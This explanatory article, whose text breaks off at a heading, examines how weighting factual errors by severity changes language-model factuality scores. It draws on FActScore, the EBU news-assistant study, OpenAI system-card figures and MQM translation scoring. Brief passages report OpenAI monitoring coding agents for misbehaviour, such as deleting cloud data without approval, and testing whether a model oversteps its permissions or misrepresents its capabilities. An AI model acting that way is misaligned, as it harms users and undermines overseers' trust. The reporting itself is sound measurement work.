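# Weighting the Severity of Factual Errors When Scoring Language Model Reliability

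## What does it mean to weight a factual error by its severity?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers that sometimes contain false statements. Researchers and developers measure how often this happens and publish a factuality score, usually a single percentage. With severity weighting, evaluators grade how serious each false statement is, and serious errors lower the score more than slight ones. The translation industry has scored translations this way for decades, today mostly under a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Most factuality scores for language models still count every error the same.

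### From an answer to a percentage

The usual unit of a factuality score is the *claim*, a single statement in a model's answer that someone can check as true or false. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year. A *factual error* is a claim that is false or isn't supported by the source it should be based on.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later work follows. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people, had annotators split each biography into claims, and had other annotators check every claim against Wikipedia. An answer with T claims, of which Wikipedia supports S, scores S/T. A model's score is the average over all the answers it gave, excluding refusals. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58.3%. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, they also built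 an automatic version in which a language model, called a *model grader*, splits each biography into claims and checks them.

Splitting an answer into claims seems to work well enough. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 machine-made claims by hand against the original answers and found one distorted and three missing. The trouble starts when the claims are added up. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every claim in an answer has equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, repeats the assumption. One system in the 2023 study dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023 instead of 2020, and called the baseball player Eric Hacker Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Each mistake counted as one wrong claim. Equal weighting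 does little harm in a sports biography, but in a medical answer it treats a wrong publication date as being as bad as a wrong drug dose.

Weighting every claim equally also rewards padding. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that FActScore and two of its successors, SAFE and VeriScore, credit a supported claim whether or not it is relevant to the question. When they filtered out the irrelevant claims, scores fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

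### Grades, weights and a worked example

An *error typology* is a fixed list of kinds of error, and annotators assign each error they find to one of them. A *severity level* is an ordered grade for how bad an error is, such as minor, major or critical. Kind and severity are separate judgements. In *Real-World Summarization*, a study of machine-written hotel descriptions, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) sorted errors into three kinds: non-checkable, misleading and incorrect. They then took 60 passages that annotators had marked as errors and graded each by its likely effect on the business. Thirty-two contained no error. Thirteen had low impact, meaning that customers were unlikely to complain, and another 13 had medium impact. The other two were bad enough that a customer would probably want compensation or the company's reputation would suffer. Incorrect statements tended to be graded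 as more severe, but the kind of error alone did not determine the grade.

Severity levels only rank errors. To get a score, evaluators also need a *severity weight* for each level, which is the number of penalty points that one error at that level adds. Suppose two models each write 100 claims and get 10 wrong, so both have a plain error rate of 10%. Model A gets 10 dates wrong, while Model B gets 8 dates and 2 drug doses wrong. If a wrong date adds 1 point and a wrong dose adds 25, Model A's penalty is 10 × 1 = 10, and Model B's is 8 × 1 + 2 × 25 = 58.

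In general, if a model makes n₁ errors at a level with weight w₁, n₂ at a level with weight w₂, and so on, its score is

(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / N

where N is the amount of material. Dividing by N is *normalisation*, and it lets evaluators compare samples of different size. The choice of N matters. Per claim, Model B's penalty is 0.58. If Model B added 100 true but trivial claims to the same answers, the penalty per claim would halve to 0.29, although a patient reading those answers would meet the same two wrong doses. Dividing by the number of answers instead would leave the penalty where it was.

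Severity weighting is easily confused with another reform, penalising wrong answers more than refusals to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues for that reform using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with the model, reports nearly the same accuracy for the two, 24% and 22%, but o4-mini answered wrongly 75% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%. A penalty for wrong answers would clearly separate the two models, but it would be the same for every wrong answer, however serious the error.

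### The case against a yes-or-no label

In a September 2025 blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Ehud Reiter argued that a plain yes or no is too crude for real use. ("Hallucination" is the field's common word for a model's false or unsupported statements.) His main example is a program that summarises doctor-patient consultations. A summary that wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while the same error about the patient's wife probably would not change the patient's care. He concluded that a system with more errors can be better if fewer of them do damage. Under the worked example's weights, a Model C with 20 wrong dates and no wrong doses in its 100 claims would have double Model B's error rate but a lower penalty, 20 against 58.

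Something similar happens with real models. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested four of them on Saudi dialect and culture, and human scorers recorded 466 errors in 124 answers. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but did not get the highest score, because some of its failures were severe and occurred on prompts worth many points. Claude Opus 5 had both the most errors and the lowest average score. The test is small, with 31 prompts per model, but it shows that ranking models by error count and ranking them by score can produce different orders.

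Reiter also complained that readers sometimes cannot agree whether there is an error at all, for example when a text calls a tourist attraction 10 km away "close". This challenges a different assumption in FActScore, that nobody can dispute whether a source supports a claim. The yes-or-no label has a decent defence here. Min and colleagues considered a "partial support" label but decided against it because its definition may be subjective and annotators may disagree about it. With their own labels, which allow no degrees of support, pairs of annotators agreed 88 to 96% of the time, depending on the system. Severity weighting is compatible with this defence, because evaluators can keep the true-or-false verdict and grade the severity of only the claims judged false.

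### Four things "severe" can mean

Two evaluators can both agree to grade severity and then grade different things. At least four are in use.

The most literal measure of severity is *distance from the truth*. A date that is off by a year is a less severe error than one that is off by a century. This measure works for quantities but works badly for almost everything else. If an answer says Geronimo was Sioux instead of Apache, there is no obvious way to quantify how far off it is.

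*Centrality* is how much a claim matters to the question. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of someone who asks how many planets the solar system has. An answer that begins with "nine" and then describes the planets correctly gets the question wrong, even though most of its claims are true. They took answers to 6,733 queries and had a language model falsify the most important fact in each. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they scored only the claims that a model grader had labelled vital, it fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. On open-ended requests, such as a biography, the vital-only score fell only slightly more than the ordinary one (82.7% to 75.4%, against 83.6% to 78.8%). Centrality is clear only when the question has a definite answer.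 Nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace, for example, so the grader labelled far more claims vital on open-ended requests.

*Power to mislead* is how likely a claim is to leave a reader with a false belief. If the correct dose is 5 milligrams, no one would act on a stated dose of 5 kilograms, but 50 milligrams is far more likely to fool someone, even though it is much closer to the truth. Literally true statements can mislead too. Reiter cites a basketball report in which one player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and "Isaiah Thomas added 15". Thomas did score 15, but he played for the other team. A scheme that grades only false claims would not penalize that sentence, though Reiter would call it a hallucination.

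*Damage* is the expected loss if people rely on the claim. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, including Reiter (2022), asked clinicians to tag an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. Schmidtová and colleagues similarly grade errors in the hotel trade by their business impact. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes to score medical answers by their risk-bearing language, such as treatment directives and cues of urgency. This only approximates damage, because a directive can be risky in form but harmless in a given case.

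Falsely reporting that the patient vomited is as far from the truth as falsely reporting that the wife did. The two errors are also about equally believable, so a doctor would accept either. But only the patient's symptom is central to the note and likely to change the treatment. The more central error is also the more harmful one here, but that isn't always the case. "Nine planets" is as central as an error can be and hurts nobody, while a wrong dose mentioned in passing, in an answer about who discovered a drug, is peripheral but could hurt someone badly.

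A case in the 2022 study resembles Reiter's example but is a little less clear-cut. Clinicians acted out mock consultations from case cards and wrote a note on each. One note about a patient with diarrhoea said that his wife and children were also unwell with vomiting, but in the recording, one child had vomited and the others were fine. The study's lead clinician judged the error non-critical. Still, illness across a household can suggest an infection or bad food, so the claim had some clinical relevance. The harm an error does depends on what else the reader knows and what they have to decide.

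Published scales often mix the senses. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades errors from 0 to 4. Its 0.5 level covers a date "off by one in an irrelevant direction" that would not mislead a careful reader, and its 1.0 level includes the wrong decade in the right century "for a less salient event". The scale combines distance, power to mislead and something like centrality into one number, so a reader of the results cannot separate them. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) uses none of the four senses. It classes a misrepresentation as minor if the summary gets one aspect of a product wrong and major if it gets more than one wrong, however serious or trivial each mistake is.

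The meaning of severity matters when someone picks a weight. The weight of 25 in the worked example implies that one wrong dose does as much damage as 25 wrong dates. Grades that annotators assigned by how far a claim was from the truth, or how central it was, don't support that claim about damage.

### Cut-off or weighted sum

There are two ways to turn grades into a score. One is a cut-off. Evaluators set a *severity threshold*, the level at or above which an error counts, and report how many errors reach it. The other is the weighted sum, in which every error counts according to its weight. A cut-off is itself a weighting: errors below the threshold have weight 0 and the rest have weight 1. The plain error rate is a weighting as well, with every weight set to 1, so no score avoids the choice. Here are the penalties per 100 claims for the three imaginary models:

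| Scoring rule | Wrong date costs | Wrong dose costs | Model A (10 dates) | Model B (8 dates, 2 doses) | Model C (20 dates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cut-off at "major" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 25 | 10 | 58 | 20 |
| Weighted sum, lower dose weight | 1 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 20 |

A cut-off is simpler for evaluators because they only have to draw one line, without deciding how many wrong dates equal one wrong dose. But errors below the line don't count, so a model with 90 wrong dates would look as good as Model A. A cut-off also doesn't distinguish a bad error from a catastrophic one. A weighted sum keeps that information, but the choice of weights can decide the result. With a dose weight of 25, Model B is worse than Model C, but with a weight of 5 it is better. Wanner and colleagues tried both approaches. Their vital-only score is a cut-off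 by centrality. They also tested weights that decline steadily down a ranking of the claims, but called the assumption behind them a strong one and left open where weight values should come from.

Claim-weighting schemes weight every claim, right or wrong, by its importance, whereas penalty schemes weight only the errors, and the results can differ. Suppose Model B makes 100 claims, including ten doses, and gets two doses and eight other claims wrong. If each dose claim has weight 25 and every other claim weight 1, the total weight is 340 and the wrong claims make up 58 of it, or 17%. If the two wrong doses were the only doses among the 100 claims, the total would be 148 and the wrong share 39%. The penalty is 58 points in both cases because a penalty scheme gives no credit for the doses the model gets right.

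AI developers have begun to publish error rates that use a severity cut-off. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a model grader with web access look for minor and major errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. OpenAI's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that the share of claims with a minor or major error was 12.7% for the older model o3 and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Either measure could serve as the *headline rate*, the single percentage for which a report is known. But the two measures differ in both the severity that counts and the unit of normalisation, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the severity threshold.

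## How much does the choice of threshold change the headline error rate?

Raising the threshold from "any error" to "serious errors only" can cut a published error rate by almost two thirds, and sometimes changes which model looks better. Most published figures don't show this effect separately because the kind of error or the unit of counting changes along with the threshold. A study of news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is an exception because it includes the raw counts for every rating.

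For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotes), sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that were not in its reporting.

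The journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. According to the study's methodology appendix, an issue is significant if it materially affects the aspect of the answer being rated. Accuracy issues are graded by their potential to mislead. "Some issues" covers minor inaccuracies "that would not materially mislead the reader", and "significant issues" covers inaccuracies "that could materially mislead the reader". These definitions overlap a little, because both cover an error that could mislead the reader but probably wouldn't.

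### From 17% to 81% with the same answers

EBU's headline rate is 45%, the share of answers with at least one significant issue. If "some issues" count too, the rate is 81%. The counts in the appendix give rates at both thresholds for individual criteria. The accuracy row below and most of the right-hand column come from adding up those counts.

| What counts as a problem | Significant issues only | Some or significant issues |
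|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, without direct quotes | 17% | 48% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 56% |
| Context | 14% | 45% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 24% |
| Any of the study's criteria | 45% | 81% |

Across the whole study, 17% of answers had a significant factual inaccuracy. Including minor inaccuracies raises the rate to 48%. Counting significant issues of every kind raises it from 17% to 45%, so the choice of error types affects the rate about as much as the threshold does.

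Lowering the threshold multiplies the sourcing rate by 1.8 and the accuracy rate by 2.8, so nobody can convert a strict rate into a lenient one without the underlying ratings. The lenient rates are also slightly less reliable, because project teams at each broadcaster checked every significant rating against the evidence, but EBU describes no such check for milder ratings, except those for sourcing.

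The threshold can also change how the assistants rank. Gemini had significant accuracy issues in 14% of its answers (94 of 675), the lowest share of the four, followed by Perplexity at 16%, Copilot at 18% and ChatGPT at 20%. When minor inaccuracies also count, Gemini's rate is 50%, worse than Copilot's 45% and Perplexity's 46% and about level with ChatGPT's 51%. Both rankings use the same raters, answers and unit, so only the threshold can explain the difference. However, with about 680 answers per assistant, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

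Gemini's lead also depends on leaving out direct quotes. Journalists found significant problems with the quotes in 20% of the Gemini answers that included them, compared with 4% for Copilot. When the EBU combined both accuracy questions, the rates for all four assistants were between 18% and 22%.

### Gemini's missing links

Gemini nevertheless did far worse than the others overall, with a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. In a press release, EBU (2025) attributed this largely to Gemini's "poor sourcing performance". Significant sourcing issues affected 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's. Only 4% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue of another kind but none in sourcing, compared with 22% of Copilot's.

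Much of the 72% comes from a rule that didn't require journalists to judge severity. The EBU counted every answer without a direct link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini answered and added that such a widely known fact didn't need a link to a NOS article. Under the rule, that answer has a significant issue, just like an answer that names the wrong pope.

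There is a good case for counting missing links, because readers can't check an answer without them. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable statements about its sources. For example, it credited CBC News with an account of the Los Angeles fires while linking to five other sites. Broadcasters have good reason to treat this as serious, since readers may hold them responsible for claims they never made. But this harm is different from giving readers a false belief about the news, and the 76% combines the two. The EBU also suspects that its own prompt contributed, because asking for a broadcaster's sources may have led Gemini to name the broadcaster without linking to it. If so, people who ask about the news without such a request would see this less often.

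For Gemini, the choice of error types matters more than the threshold. Its rate of significant inaccuracies is 14%, which rises to 50% if minor inaccuracies are added and to 76% if the other kinds of significant issue are added. For Copilot, the threshold matters more, as the same additions raise its rate from 18% to 45% and 37%. Whether Gemini improved also depends on which error type is counted. The EBU compared 362 BBC answers from an earlier round of the study, which the BBC ran alone, with 237 from the second round. Over about six months, Gemini's rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%, but its rate of significant sourcing issues stayed at about 47%.

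The news coverage did not make this distinction. Reuters (2025) opened its story by reporting that assistants "misrepresent news content in nearly half their responses". That figure, 45%, includes answers whose only significant fault is a missing link. The share with significant accuracy issues, including misquotations, was 20%.

### How o3 and GPT-4o change places

The threshold's effect is harder to isolate in the two error rates that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, because the rates also differ in unit. Besides gpt-5-thinking and o3, OpenAI charted gpt-5-main, the faster of the main GPT-5 models, and its predecessor GPT-4o.

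| Model | Wrong claims, any severity | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. The number of claims per answer probably explains this better than the idea that o3 makes fewer but worse mistakes.

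The last column is calculated from the other figures and was not reported by OpenAI. If an average answer has C correct claims, and a share p of all claims is wrong, the answer has C / (1 − p) claims in total, of which C × p / (1 − p) are wrong. This gives 7.7 × 0.127 / 0.873, or 1.12 wrong claims per answer, for o3 and 6.8 × 0.129 / 0.871, or 1.01, for GPT-4o.

o3 falls behind GPT-4o when errors are counted per answer instead of per claim, with errors of every severity included. It makes more mistakes per answer because it makes more claims, about 8.8 against 7.8. Severity, if anything, slightly favours o3, which has 11% more wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o but only 7% more answers with a major error. The gap in the per-claim error rate is only 0.2 points, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in its discussion of the test, so the two models may be level on that measure. Even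 then, o3 would make more errors per answer because its answers are longer.

OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main's share of wrong claims is 26% smaller than GPT-4o's, and that 44% fewer of its answers contain a major error. Most of the 18-point gap between these figures comes from counting per answer instead of per claim, not from a drop in severity. Wrong claims per answer fell from 1.01 to 0.63, or 38%, which accounts for 12 of the 18 points. Counting per answer favours gpt-5-main because it makes only about 6.5 claims per answer to GPT-4o's 7.8, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to include a major error. The 44% reduction therefore comes partly from better accuracy and partly from saying less. Users also get fewer correct claims per answer, 5.9 instead of 6.8.

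Severity seems to matter more in the comparison of gpt-5-thinking with o3. OpenAI's two figures for the improvement are 65% and 78%, and the number of wrong claims per answer fell by 70%. Switching the unit from claims to answers therefore accounts for 5 of the 13 points between OpenAI's figures, and everything else, including severity, accounts for the other 8. For every 100 wrong claims, o3 has about 20 answers with a major error and gpt-5-thinking has 14. GPT-4o has 20 and gpt-5-main has 19, so gpt-5-thinking is the only one of the four models that stands out as making milder errors.

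Even those last 8 points may not come entirely from severity. OpenAI's measure counts an answer with three major errors only once, so a model scores better if its major errors cluster in a few answers than if they are spread out. The arithmetic also assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers instead of averaging each answer's error rate. The comparison would be much cleaner if OpenAI's chart also showed the share of answers with an error of any severity.

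Both measures rely on a model grader, which OpenAI checked by asking people to judge the same claims independently. The people and the grader agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was correct. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The check covered only whether claims were correct, and OpenAI gives no agreement figure for whether an error was minor or major, although the second measure depends on that distinction.

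The 75% agreement between the grader and people is also a little odd. Suppose the grader marks 13% of claims as wrong, roughly the rate for o3 and GPT-4o, and people mark fewer. Then the two can disagree on at most 26% of claims, and they could disagree on 25% only if they almost never flagged the same claim. More likely, the sample contained an unusually large share of doubtful claims, in which case agreement on ordinary claims would be higher than 75%.

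The choice of questions can change the result more than the choice of threshold does. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered wrongly 40% of the time and o3 46%, a relative reduction of 13%. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the reduction in wrong claims was 65%. On prompts that ask for long factual answers, such as biographies, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made more than five times fewer errors than o3, a reduction of over 80%. Every error counts equally in all three figures, so severity explains none of the difference between these reductions.

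### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI kept both measures for a few months, and they still appeared in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December card for GPT-5.2. The company described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The news site AIgazine presented the same results as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40%. It listed rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

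If AIgazine's values are right, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims had fallen from 4.5% to 1.1% since August, while its share of answers with a major error had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI describes the two measures in nearly the same words in both cards, so something other than the definitions probably changed, such as the prompts, the grader or the version of the model. Rates from different cards are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same name and threshold.

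By April 2026 the rate for major errors had gone. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested the model on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and it counted errors without grading them. It reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. Severity plays no part in this example, and the improvement still shrinks from 23% to 3% when the unit changes. (Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" is possible only if no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may have meant 23% fewer wrong claims.)

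The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that testing on flagged conversations should give any new model a small edge, because the test consists of cases where older models are known to have failed. A new model that was no more accurate overall would still get some of those cases right.

The card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, follows the same approach, and so does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. The Astra card's section on hallucinations measures whether an answer contains any error and whether the model repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. OpenAI concludes that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is significantly less likely to repeat a flagged one. OpenAI now reports the share of answers with any error, which would have made the 2025 chart much easier to interpret, but it no longer reports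 a separate rate for major errors.

The measure of repeated errors applies a kind of severity threshold, because someone found each error bad enough to report. But users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who knows that Pope Francis has died will catch an answer that names him as the current pope, but a patient who believes a wrong dose has no reason to flag it. The most misleading errors are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the test.

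OpenAI has also accounted for severity by choosing high-stakes prompts. According to FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, the company reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations flagged by users. Selecting questions by their stakes takes less work than grading every error and keeps sports trivia out of the average, but it doesn't separate slight errors from serious ones within an answer.

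OpenAI does grade severity when it monitors its models for misbehaviour as coding agents. Its scale for GPT-5.6 ran from 0 to 4, with level 3 meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 across several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was mild, and the rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models. Counting every incident would therefore have ranked GPT-5.5 below GPT-5.4, while a cut-off at level 3 would have shown a tie.

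### The Astra rate that moved on launch day

The most visible hallucination rate for Astra came from OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for *Fortune*. Early copies from that afternoon gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a copy from 5:20 p.m. gave 2% and 9.4%. Both rates were back at their original values by the time the article appeared the next evening.

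OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The gap between Astra and Sol was about 7 or 8 points in both pairs of rates, but Astra's relative improvement over Sol went from 66% to 79% and back again. That 13-point change is almost exactly the difference between OpenAI's two figures for gpt-5-thinking against o3, which were 65% for errors of any severity per claim and 78% for answers with a major error. A revision of two or three points in the rates, with no announced change in what counts as an error, shifted the claimed improvement as much as changing both the threshold and the unit had a year earlier.

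It is unclear whether the 4.2% refers to factual errors about the world. A later copy of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure under "Alignment" as the result of an internal hallucination benchmark, beside tests of whether the model oversteps its permissions. The accompanying text describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is also about three, so the benchmark and this evaluation may be the same test, although OpenAI does not say so. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers Forlini interviewed, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

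## How does translation quality assessment turn errors into a score?

An evaluator marks every error in a translation, gives each one penalty points for its type and severity, adds up the points and divides by the number of words. The client decides beforehand how many points are acceptable, and the translation passes or fails accordingly. Translation companies arrived at this procedure because their earlier verdicts, like Astra's hallucination rate, came with too little detail for anyone to check.

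### From second opinions to scorecards

Into the 1990s, people usually checked a translation by asking another linguist for an opinion. One American company sent the Korean translation of a manual to a reviewer, who called it unusable and wanted it redone from scratch. A second reviewer called the same translation excellent. Korean has seven levels of formality, and the first reviewer had only wanted a more formal one than the translator chose.

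Companies responded with scorecards, usually spreadsheets in which a reviewer entered the number of errors in each category. Two became shared models. The LISA QA Model, from the Localization Industry Standards Association, covered software and its documentation, with about 20 error categories and three severity levels worth 1, 5 and 10 points. The other, SAE J2450, grew out of a task force of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, and the engineering association SAE first issued it in 2001. According to *J2450*, by the translation company EC Innovations, it has seven categories and two severity levels, and a wrong term carries a penalty of 5 points if it is serious and 2 if it is minor.

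J2450 also has rules for doubtful cases, according to Milestone Localization's *Introduction to SAE J2450*. If an error fits several categories, the evaluator picks the one listed first. If the evaluator can't tell whether an error is serious, they count it as serious. The second rule makes sense for a workshop manual, where a mistake about brakes may kill someone. It also means a hesitant evaluator gives more penalty points than a confident one for the same errors.

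Each scorecard suited one kind of text, but companies used them for others. SAE International's *Translation Quality Metric* (2016) warns that J2450 ignores style and so is unsuitable for owner's manuals and marketing. The spreadsheets also recorded how many errors a reviewer had found but not where, so a translator who disagreed with the total could not look up the errors behind it.

Researchers at DFKI, a German AI institute, developed MQM between 2012 and 2014 to solve these problems. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, described the industry's view of quality as "highly fragmented", partly because translation projects differ so much. When MQM's designers compared nine existing error lists and checking tools, they counted 145 types of error. Only one, failure to follow terminology guidelines, appeared in all nine. They built MQM as a catalogue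 from which each project takes the error types it needs.

### Purpose before errors

The project manager bases that selection on the specification, a written agreement between client and translator about who the text is for and what it has to do. *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium, defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications". If the specification says that style doesn't matter, the evaluator shouldn't mark clumsy sentences as errors. The online tutorial *Preliminary Stage* points out that an error can be critical in one project and minor or neutral in another, and concludes that no universal metric is possible. If nobody wrote a specification, the tutorial advises the project manager to reconstruct one by educated guess before the marking starts.

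Even a perfectly faithful translation can be unfit for its purpose. A 2018 draft of the error catalogue, published by W3C's Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group, gives the example of a service manual for a British car with the steering wheel on the right. A version for the United States needs left and right swapped in some descriptions of parts, or it will send American mechanics to the wrong side of the car.

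Chatbot users rarely supply anything like a specification, so whoever grades the errors has to assume what the user wanted the answer for, and the grade depends on that assumption. Reiter's example of the vomiting patient works only because everyone knows how doctors use consultation notes.

The full catalogue has more than 100 error types, arranged as a tree. In the current version, the top-level branches are terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Accuracy divides into types such as mistranslation, omission and addition. The W3C draft recommends checking as few types as will meet users' needs, so many projects use few types below the top level. "Accuracy" here means fidelity to the original text, so if the original wrongly says that Marie Curie was born in Paris, an accurate translation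 repeats the error.

### Marking and grading

The evaluator, ideally a professional translator, compares the translation with the original, marks each error and gives it a type and a severity level. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out MQM's default severity levels. The paper presents the scoring models of the MQM Council, the volunteer group that maintains the framework. Most of the 13 authors work in the translation industry or for its large clients.

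| Level | Multiplier | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | The client changes a term after delivery |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | "To who it may concern" |
| Major | 5 | Serious loss of meaning or usability, or an error in a prominent place | A book on insects translates the Italian *ape* (bee) as "monkey" |
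| Critical | 25 | The whole text is unfit for its purpose, or there is a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm | A load limit for a centrifuge changes from 2 pounds to 2 kilograms |

Only the critical level refers directly to damage. An error can be major because it obscures the meaning or because it sits in an important part of the text, which is closer to what section one called centrality. Projects may change the default multipliers, which Lommel and colleagues justify mainly by saying that the steps between levels should be exponential.

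Evaluators also need a rule for repeated errors. If a translator mistranslates a technical term that appears 20 times in 1,000 words, counting every use as a major error deducts 100 points, while counting the error once deducts 5. W3C's glossary allows evaluators to count repeats of the same error at a reduced rate. In one template described in *What is MQM*, by the translation software company Smartling, repeats have neutral severity by default and add no penalty. This treats the error as one wrong decision by the translator, even though the reader sees it 20 times.

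### Thirty-eight points

The score is the weighted sum from the worked example in section one with one more factor, a weight for the type of error. For each combination of type and severity, the evaluator multiplies three numbers, then adds up the results:

penalty points = sum of (number of errors × type weight × severity multiplier)

raw score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

A 1,000-word sample with 3 minor errors, 2 major errors and 1 critical error has a penalty of 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 38 points when every type weight is at its default of 1. Its score is 100 × (1 − 38/1,000) = 96.2. The critical error is one of six errors but accounts for 25 of the 38 points, or about two thirds.

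Type weights let a client count some kinds of error more heavily in a particular job. A law firm might give accuracy a higher weight than style, and an advertiser might do the reverse. The tutorial *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025) gives an example with ten minor errors with type weight 1 and two major errors with type weight 2. The minor errors add 10 penalty points and the major errors add 20 (2 errors × severity 5 × type weight 2), for a total of 30. Without the extra weight, the total would be 20. Because severity and type weight are multiplied, a minor error with type weight 5 adds as many points as a major error with type weight 1, so readers can't tell from the total which one occurred.

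Many users do not adjust the type weights. *LQM* (2026), which adapts MQM to grade machine translations by linguistic level, keeps the multipliers of 1, 5 and 25 and sets every type weight to 1.

Lommel and colleagues' description of the raw score as the share of the text that is free of errors is only figuratively true. The sample's six errors might affect six words or sixty, so its score of 96.2 doesn't mean that 962 of its 1,000 words are right. The raw score can also be negative. Forty critical errors in 1,000 words would bring it to 0, and another would take it below 0. *LQM* sets negative scores to 0, which matters for short texts. Under its formula, any sentence of up to 25 words with one critical error scores 0, and a second critical error doesn't lower the score further.

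The penalty is usually divided by the number of words in the original text, not the translation, so padding a translation doesn't improve its score. If a translator uses 1,200 words for a 1,000-word original, the penalty is still divided by 1,000. Factuality scores have no such fixed word count, because the length of an answer depends on the chatbot.

### What counts as a pass

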